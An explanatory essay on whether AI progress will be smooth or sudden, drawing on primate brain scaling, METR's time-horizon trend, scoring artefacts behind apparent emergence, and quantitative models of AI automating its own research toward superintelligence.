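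Brain size is a poor guide to ability at the extremes. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* notes that honeybees, whose brains weigh about a milligram, can navigate mazes and landscapes as well as mammals do. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, which cancels some of the benefit of size. Most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. Counting only neurons in the cortex puts humans back above elephants, but it also changes the distance between humans and apes.

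### The human brain as a larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel supplied much of the evidence that the human brain follows the same scaling pattern as other primate brains. She developed a way to count cells by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid and sampling the nuclei in it. She found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) therefore describes it as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. Biologists had long considered it exceptional, with an oversized cortex and some 100 billion neurons.

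In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains do, so a brain ten times as heavy has far fewer than ten times as many neurons. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have only about 12 billion. Primate brains grow mostly by adding neurons of about the same size, so the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain weight. Humans have the largest brain built this way, and Herculano-Houzel argued that this explains their abilities more than any unusual design does.

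If she is right, evolution turned a chimpanzee-like brain into a human one mostly by enlarging it. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, used this comparison in 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. According to the *scaling hypothesis*, which he defended, once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour by training larger networks. More powerful networks would then be enlarged versions of weaker ones, much as human brains look like enlarged primate brains.

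This is the scale reading of the hominin analogy, but Branwen applied it to a research programme in which progress follows a curve. Error in predicting text fell smoothly as models grew larger. He also stressed that nobody had predicted some of what GPT-3 could do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. His essay therefore supports both those who expect steady progress and those who expect surprises in the abilities people care about.

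Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Her count doesn't show how much design contributed to human intelligence, because two brains with the same number of neurons could have very different connections. Her result is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's view that the important changes were algorithmic.

### A steeper line for hominins

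In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing while the supply of human text was not. To show that AI might scale in a different way, he presented a chart of brain mass against body mass, in which the line for hominins was steeper than the line for most other mammals.

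Both axes of the chart were logarithmic, so the slope of a line is the exponent *k* in

brain mass ∝ (body mass)ᵏ.

For mammals in general, *k* is about 0.75, but for hominins it is much higher. Using rough figures, if an early hominin weighed 35 kilograms and had a 450-gram brain, and a modern human weighs 60 kilograms and has a 1,350-gram brain, *k* is log 3/log 1.7, or about 2. With the usual mammalian *k*, the same increase in body mass would have made the brain only about 1.5 times as heavy, instead of three times.

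A 2009 analysis found that the human brain is only about 10 percent heavier than expected for a primate with a human-sized body, suggesting that human brains are ordinary. But *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* warns that such comparisons can mislead, because they treat species as independent when related species resemble each other through shared ancestry. After accounting for this and including fossils, the paper found that the relationship between brain and body size shifted when hominins split from other primates, and that the increase in brain size accelerated within the hominins.

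Sutskever's chart is therefore sound as biology, but it is limited evidence about AI because it compares brain size with body size and doesn't measure ability. It is also unclear what body size would correspond to in AI. At most, the chart shows a long-standing relationship changing for one group, which is roughly how Sutskever presented it. Scores on Epoch's capability index changed slope in a similar way, rising faster but without a jump, after developers began training models to reason at length.

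Both sides can cite the same brain data because they compare different things. Humans fall on the primate trend line when neuron count is plotted against brain mass, but hominins depart from the mammalian trend when brain mass is plotted against body mass. Forecasters want to know how much each extra neuron added to an animal's abilities, which neither comparison shows and no one has a unit to measure. Ability seems to rise steadily if the steps from dog to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human are counted as equal, but it seems to jump with humans if it is measured by what a species has built. Much of that jump may come from accumulated culture. AI developers are better placed to compare abilities because they can give every model the same tests, while nobody can test extinct species such as *Homo erectus*.

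## Extrapolating measured trends

When Cotra made her 2020 forecast, she thought AI's abilities were too hard to measure to extrapolate directly. She now works at METR, a nonprofit whose best-known chart people use to extrapolate them. Researchers give successive models the same tests, fit a curve to the results and extend it. This method requires no evidence about brains or fossils, but it assumes that the tests measure something that matters outside them and that whatever drove past progress will continue.

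### Timing tasks with people

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR chose this measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any one of them.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

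Each AI then attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit that AI's results. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. On the curve determined by these two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43 percent, so GPT-5 should complete an eight-hour task about 26 percent of the time.

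The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended, and AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

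For 29 percent of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set, METR had to rely on an expert's estimate of how long a person would take. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

### From a work week to a work year

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period but only 130.8 days for models released since 2023.

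By then the tests were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published on November 20, 2026, used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

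If a work week is 40 hours and the trend continues, the horizon in hours after *m* months will be

40 × 2^(*m*/3.6).

After a year, the horizon would be about 400 hours, or ten work weeks. A work year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times the current horizon. Reaching that would take 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, so AI would get there in the summer of 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would take until early 2030.

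Errors in the human times matter less than the choice of slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the 2028 date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. METR's harder tasks may have gone to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

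Extrapolating the recent trend would have predicted 2026's growth in time horizons well. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She had guessed 24 hours, in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The horizon reached about 40 hours by November. Extending the faster trend since 2023 from Opus 4.5 would have given about 35 hours.

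It is less clear what a horizon of a work year would mean outside the tests. METR's update included tasks where success depends on judgement, such as designing a new test of AI abilities. Its staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolation gave the leading model of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI estimated about 12 minutes for its own models on real research tasks. When both figures were for the same models, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam acknowledged the objections that Anthropic may be far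 ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap this large suggests that METR's horizon is a poor guide to how much of a real job AI can do.

### Counting OOMs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had popularised extrapolating trends in the inputs to AI instead of its test results in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that physical compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic efficiency by about the same amount. He added gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model make better use of its existing abilities, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step.

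A similar increase had taken AI from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected another increase of about that size by 2027, so he thought it strikingly plausible that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by then.

His count has held up well. Effective compute has grown at about the rate he gave, and training models to reason at length was the sort of unhobbling he had in mind. His conversion from OOMs to abilities has held up less well. Like the ladder of animal brains, it puts AI on a single scale of intelligence, though it marks the scale in school years. Models that can prove famous conjectures but can't design a useful test for METR don't fit on that scale. His method also gives no reason why the next five OOMs should add as much as the last five did. He has to assume they will, though this is a more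 direct assumption than that AI will repeat what happened to apes.

### Telling a jump from a change of slope

A jump and a change of slope look the same at first, because both begin with a model well above the old trend line. Later models follow a new line parallel to the old one after a jump, but land further and further above the old line after a change of slope.

The speed of the trend also affects what counts as a large jump. AI Impacts set the bar for a rare jump at ten years of progress. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by about 145,000, taking it from one hour to about 70 years of full-time work. A much smaller jump could still be very important.

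The trend seems to have steepened since 2024. Ryan Greenblatt put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that greatly expanded reinforcement learning would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. But GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours, and Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found no very large jumps along the way.

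Part of the apparent speed-up may come from using human time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed that range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 50. But the horizon has kept growing quickly well beyond 30 minutes, so this can't explain the whole speed-up.

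The acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a test that doesn't let models use outside tools, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. In November 2026 the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

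The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months) at developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of known software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

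A chart of discovered software flaws can jump because people searched harder, even if AI's ability to find flaws improved gradually. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 average, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily tested program that other AI tools had already searched.

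Whether a model breaks a trend also depends on which models the trend includes. Naam argued that Mythos broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend across companies, because Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Greenblatt disputed that the comparison was meaningful.

Later models suggest that the slope changed too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the main finding as progress roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes the speed-up mostly to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A commenter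 who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) thought that a jump alone didn't fit, but that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well.

Seven months is far less than the ten years that AI Impacts looked for. If Mythos was a jump, it was a small one by that measure and largely confined to one skill. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph doesn't rule out a huge jump in practical impact.

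### Crashing waves and rising tides

A steady trend in the horizon could still feel sudden to someone whose tasks are all about the same length. If an AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, each new model moves that drop to longer tasks, and AI quickly goes from almost always failing at the tasks in between to almost always succeeding. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call this pattern a crashing wave. If the success rate depends only weakly on task length, a better model does slightly better at every length, which they call a rising tide.

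To find out which is more common, the MIT FutureTech researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They kept only text-based tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and had 5 language models from a pool of 41 answer each example. People with experience of the work then gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

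Across all models, 60 percent of answers reached that level, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Task length made little difference. Starting from a 60 percent success rate, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 7 percentage points lower, and in about half of the job categories the researchers found no statistically significant effect of length. When they analysed METR's original data the same way, the slope was four times as steep, so a tenfold increase in length would lower success from 60 percent to about 34 percent.

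Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. But larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. This is some evidence against the scale reading of the hominin analogy, according to which a bigger version of the same design should gain most on the hardest work.

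The study also shows why doubling times can mislead. The task length at which models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than in METR's data, yet the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, a small improvement greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. If success rates fell as steeply with task length as in METR's data and improved at the same rate, the doubling time would be about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which they project will reach 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030.

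Their result is good evidence against sudden surges in ordinary written work, but the tasks leave out much of what makes long projects hard. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the researchers asked for answers of at most 700 words. An AI didn't have to explore a codebase, recover from its own mistakes or deal with anyone else. METR's tasks require more of this, which may partly explain why task length matters so much more for them. Mertens and colleagues also suggest that METR's tasks are more like puzzles with one correct result.

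### Whether the scoring creates the surprise

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, with little sign of it in between. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed many such abilities in language models, which seemed to support the idea of a threshold. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how researchers scored the tests.

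Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is *s*, its score is *s*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy per digit rises in equal steps, but the score stays near zero and then jumps. Counting correct digits would have shown that the jump was coming.

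This explains how a jump can appear without a sudden change in the model, but the jump can still matter. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one users care about. Forecasters can use the argument to look for a measure that rises early, if they know in advance which ability to measure.

The same arithmetic may explain the growth of time horizons. If one mistake ruins a long task, its steps are like the chain of animals copying a skill, and halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task an AI can complete. Steady improvement in reliability would then make the horizon grow exponentially, without any threshold.

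Mythos is a useful recent case of an apparent jump in ability. It could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do. Epoch AI found large improvements both on ExploitGym, which gives credit only for complete success, and on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for up to 16 intermediate steps, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jump. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model continued the earlier trend on self-contained hacking puzzles but improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps.

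Test scores can also hide a jump in capability. Some people thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5, partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests. The difference became clear only on harder ones.

Lewis (2026) takes the criticism further in *General capability*, arguing that you can call a model a big leap only if you have a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth. AI has no such scale, so neither a smooth curve on one measure nor a jump on another is the true shape of progress. The comparison of apes with humans also lacks such a scale.

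### Where a threshold would show

No trend can rule out a threshold that AI hasn't reached yet, and the people who measure horizons don't claim that one can. Nguyen and Fithian note that the exponential growth is an empirical observation, since METR doesn't use release dates to estimate each horizon. But a threshold that could lie anywhere is consistent with any trend, so people who expect one should say which measurement will jump and roughly when.

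METR's judgement tasks are a reasonable place to look for a threshold. If one model's test designs were all useless and its successor's were mostly good, while scores on checkable tasks stayed on their old trend, that would be much better evidence of a threshold than another year of fast progress in programming. A slow rise from occasional to frequent success would be evidence against a threshold, at least for designing tests.

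Forecasters can also build a threshold into the curve. With a constant doubling time, the horizon keeps growing but is always finite. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, instead used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The usual argument for this is that going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may require new skills, but someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. If so, length stops mattering at some finite level of skill.

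If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took, infinitely many doublings take a total of *d*/(1 − *r*) months. With the current doubling time of 3.6 months and each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last, the total is 36 months. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026.

| Length of task | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
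|---|---|---|
| One work month | July 2027 | June 2027 |
| One work year | July 2028 | March 2028 |
| Ten work years | July 2029 | September 2028 |
| Any length | never | November 2029 |

By November 2029, the curve with a constant doubling time reaches about 20 years of work. The curve with a shrinking doubling time has no limit by then, so it reintroduces a threshold. Unlike the supposed threshold between apes and humans, this one would be foreseeable, because the doublings get visibly shorter as it approaches.

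The doubling times for AI time horizons have been getting shorter, from about 210 days to 185, 135 and now around 110. That fits a superexponential curve, but it also fits a doubling time that stayed constant except for two drops, one when developers introduced reasoning models and another when AI began speeding up research. METR found in its 2025 paper that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, but that comparison predates most of the speed-up. The curve in *AI 2027* also rose too fast at first. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that it put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes.

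Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), two of whom helped write *AI 2027*, acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement over how much the trend bends can lead to vastly different predictions. They also find it unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those programmers. The table suggests another reason not to rely on the horizon alone. The two curves reach a horizon of one work month less than two weeks apart, so measurements over the next several months will barely help anyone choose between them.

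## Models of AI improving its own software

Measured trends could keep getting steeper if AI does more and more of the research behind them. The argument for a fast takeoff now rests mostly on models of this process. These models usually hold the supply of chips fixed, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating through better algorithms and training data alone.

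### Harder problems and more researchers

Suppose AI does all the research at an AI company. When software efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the next doubling will take more work, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

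If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers do the work, so it takes only 71 percent as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and even with twice the researchers it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took 4.5 months. That is the figure for recent gains in training efficiency used by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

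| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 384 years |
| 0.7 | 135% | 20 years |
| 1 | 100% | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.5 | 79% | 20 months |
| 2 | 71% | 15 months |

Progress fades when *r* is below 1 and accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the equation, accelerating progress becomes infinite in a finite time, so the equation must fail at some point, and *r* must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

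### Estimates of *r*

Davidson's 2023 economic model used a figure of 1.25 for software. In 2025 he developed the idea in two papers for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In the first, he and Daniel Eth argued that *r* could well be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI did all the research. They relied heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

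The second paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden, simulated how far such an acceleration would go. The simulation had four main inputs: the initial speed-up from automating research, the distance to the limits of software, how much adding researchers in parallel helps, and *r*. Forethought summarises the result as a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which included growth in computing power.

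Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill then estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, used these estimates to project the pace of AI progress. With the averages for the three subfields, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months AI would be improving ten times as fast as now.

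That calculation depends on both *r* and how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It uses averages in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprisingly high, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. In Davidson's 2023 model, doubling the number made progress only 1.6 times as fast. With that figure, and *r* still at about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take about 33 months instead of 17.

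The estimates of *r* may also be too high. The supply of chips grew rapidly during the years they cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments, or from methods that work well only in very large models. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of mediocre ones, though Chan and colleagues point out that even a great many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

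### Experiments need chips too

OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate around 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. If one researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, the automated workforce would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

Those researchers would have to share the chips available for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In their main model, researchers can do so easily. Their alternative model accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow. In that model, researchers can hardly make up for the shortage,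 and millions of extra ones would mostly be waiting for chips. The same data therefore suggest that a software explosion is either plausible or close to impossible, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need, which is a common reply to this objection. But they reduce what the leading models need by the same factor, so companies train more powerful ones, and if experiments have to grow with those models, nothing is gained. A better reply is that experiments might not have to grow. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will perform, and a huge AI workforce could improve those predictions or concentrate on ideas that need little computing power. Nobody knows how far this would go. Training runs, which can last three months or more, also cause delay.

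Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest ways to measure how AI progress depends on labour and computing power. An AI company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. More cheaply, it could ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How strong the loop is now

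Most estimates of *r* describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's capability index.

Raising the index by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15 percent more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 15 percent more efficiency takes about 15 percent more effort. If a one-point improvement in AI raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, it supplies enough extra effort for the next point, and progress can accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

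The loop is therefore about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be. A loop of that strength still matters. If it stayed constant, each gain would lead to a further gain 0.6 times as large, and the total would be

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 2.5

times what people would have achieved without it. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger, so acceleration could become self-sustaining soon.

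The calculation is very rough. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and nobody outside the companies knows how the companies divide their research budgets. The calculation also counts both people's work and computing power as research effort, while Ho and Whitfill count only people's work. Counting only people's work should give a lower return than counting both, yet Ho and Whitfill's estimates are higher than the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. Ho and Whitfill may therefore be crediting researchers with progress that came from computing power.

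The loop could also be strong at first and then stall. Suppose training a model has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software: it lets the same chips do more AI research, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The second effect becomes crucial when a few tasks that still need people hold up all the others.

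### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

The best-known forecast based on this kind of feedback is the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in a matter of months during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that everyone on the team had considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had already moved his own median later by the time they published the scenario.

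To calculate the takeoff, the writers estimated how long human researchers alone would need between milestones, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. Some of the later steps also required a value for *r*, which they worked out backwards from their guess about the first step. They used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which means each doubling took 64 or 78 percent as long as the last, respectively. These values came mostly from judgement about how hard the steps would be, not from measured progress in algorithms.

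In December 2025 the same group replaced this calculation with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It runs from the present to superintelligence through these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all of an AI company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the company's best researcher and do all its AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
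| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

After coding, the model focuses mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster programming helps less and less once chips limit research, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In the model, if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, those improvements alone would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last.

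With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. But in 38 percent of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 percent they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*. Takeoff can be fast even if the doublings don't get shorter, because the model also includes a growing supply of chips. In the model, the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence was 26 percent within a year and 43 percent within three. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

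Forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive depend on different evidence. METR objected in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one setting, which controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the arrival date from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters have since relied less on time horizons. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

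Later in 2026, AI Futures Project added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2 and that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which he treated as something like a lower bound, it would take 44 months. The result is therefore much less sensitive than that of a forecast that depends on how sharply a curve bends.

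The same update simulated the training runs needed to turn better algorithms into a better model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### The human range as a unit

These forecasters stopped using the brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI needs because they thought tests of existing AI were better evidence. But the model still uses people as the unit for measuring the later milestones.

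The model places an AI on a bell curve of human researchers. Suppose the best researcher at a company is one in a thousand, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher is then three times as far above the median, at 9.3 standard deviations, which would occur in about one in 10²⁰ people. Suppose also that the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median one, and that every further 3.1 standard deviations multiplies this by 3.7 again. The superintelligent researcher would get 3.7³, or about 51, times as much as the median. No people exist at that level to check this against, so the figure comes entirely from extending a pattern found within the human range.

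The choice of two gaps is a convention, and requiring only one would halve the distance beyond the best researcher. The speed at which AI crosses the human range matters more, because it helps determine whether the process accelerates at all. The forecasters estimated this speed from how quickly AI had gone from poor to excellent human performance on various measures.

In 2026 Lifland raised his setting for how fast AI moves through the human range from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the best researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4. If nothing else in the original calculation changed, each doubling of research speed would take about 7 percent longer than the last, instead of 20 percent longer. With Kokotajlo's speed of 3, each doubling would take about 11 percent less time than the last. The two forecasters' disagreement about this speed is therefore enough to determine whether better taste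 alone can sustain an explosion.

Davidson and Houlden interpret their results using a similar unit, the gap between top and median experts. They treat a millionfold gain in software efficiency as putting AI three of these gaps above top experts, so each gap takes about a hundredfold gain. If each gap took only a tenfold gain, the same explosion would put AI six gaps above top experts in the same amount of time.

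This resembles the IQ comparison in Davidson's earlier report, but it uses differences in what researchers accomplish, does not convert them into brain volume, and does not draw on how humans surpassed apes.

### The brain as a limit on efficiency

Biology matters more directly to estimates of how much AI software can improve. Davidson and Houlden base theirs partly on human learning. A person becomes an expert with about 10²⁴ FLOP of brain activity, the figure behind Cotra's lifetime anchor. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, software can become at least 10,000 times more efficient, since that improvement would only match how efficiently the brain learns.

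Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a gain of four orders of magnitude equals about four years of progress. If software could never become more efficient than the brain, an explosion could still produce the three years of progress that Forethought considers likely, but not ten. Ten years of progress would take about ten orders of magnitude, so software would have to become a million times more efficient than the brain.

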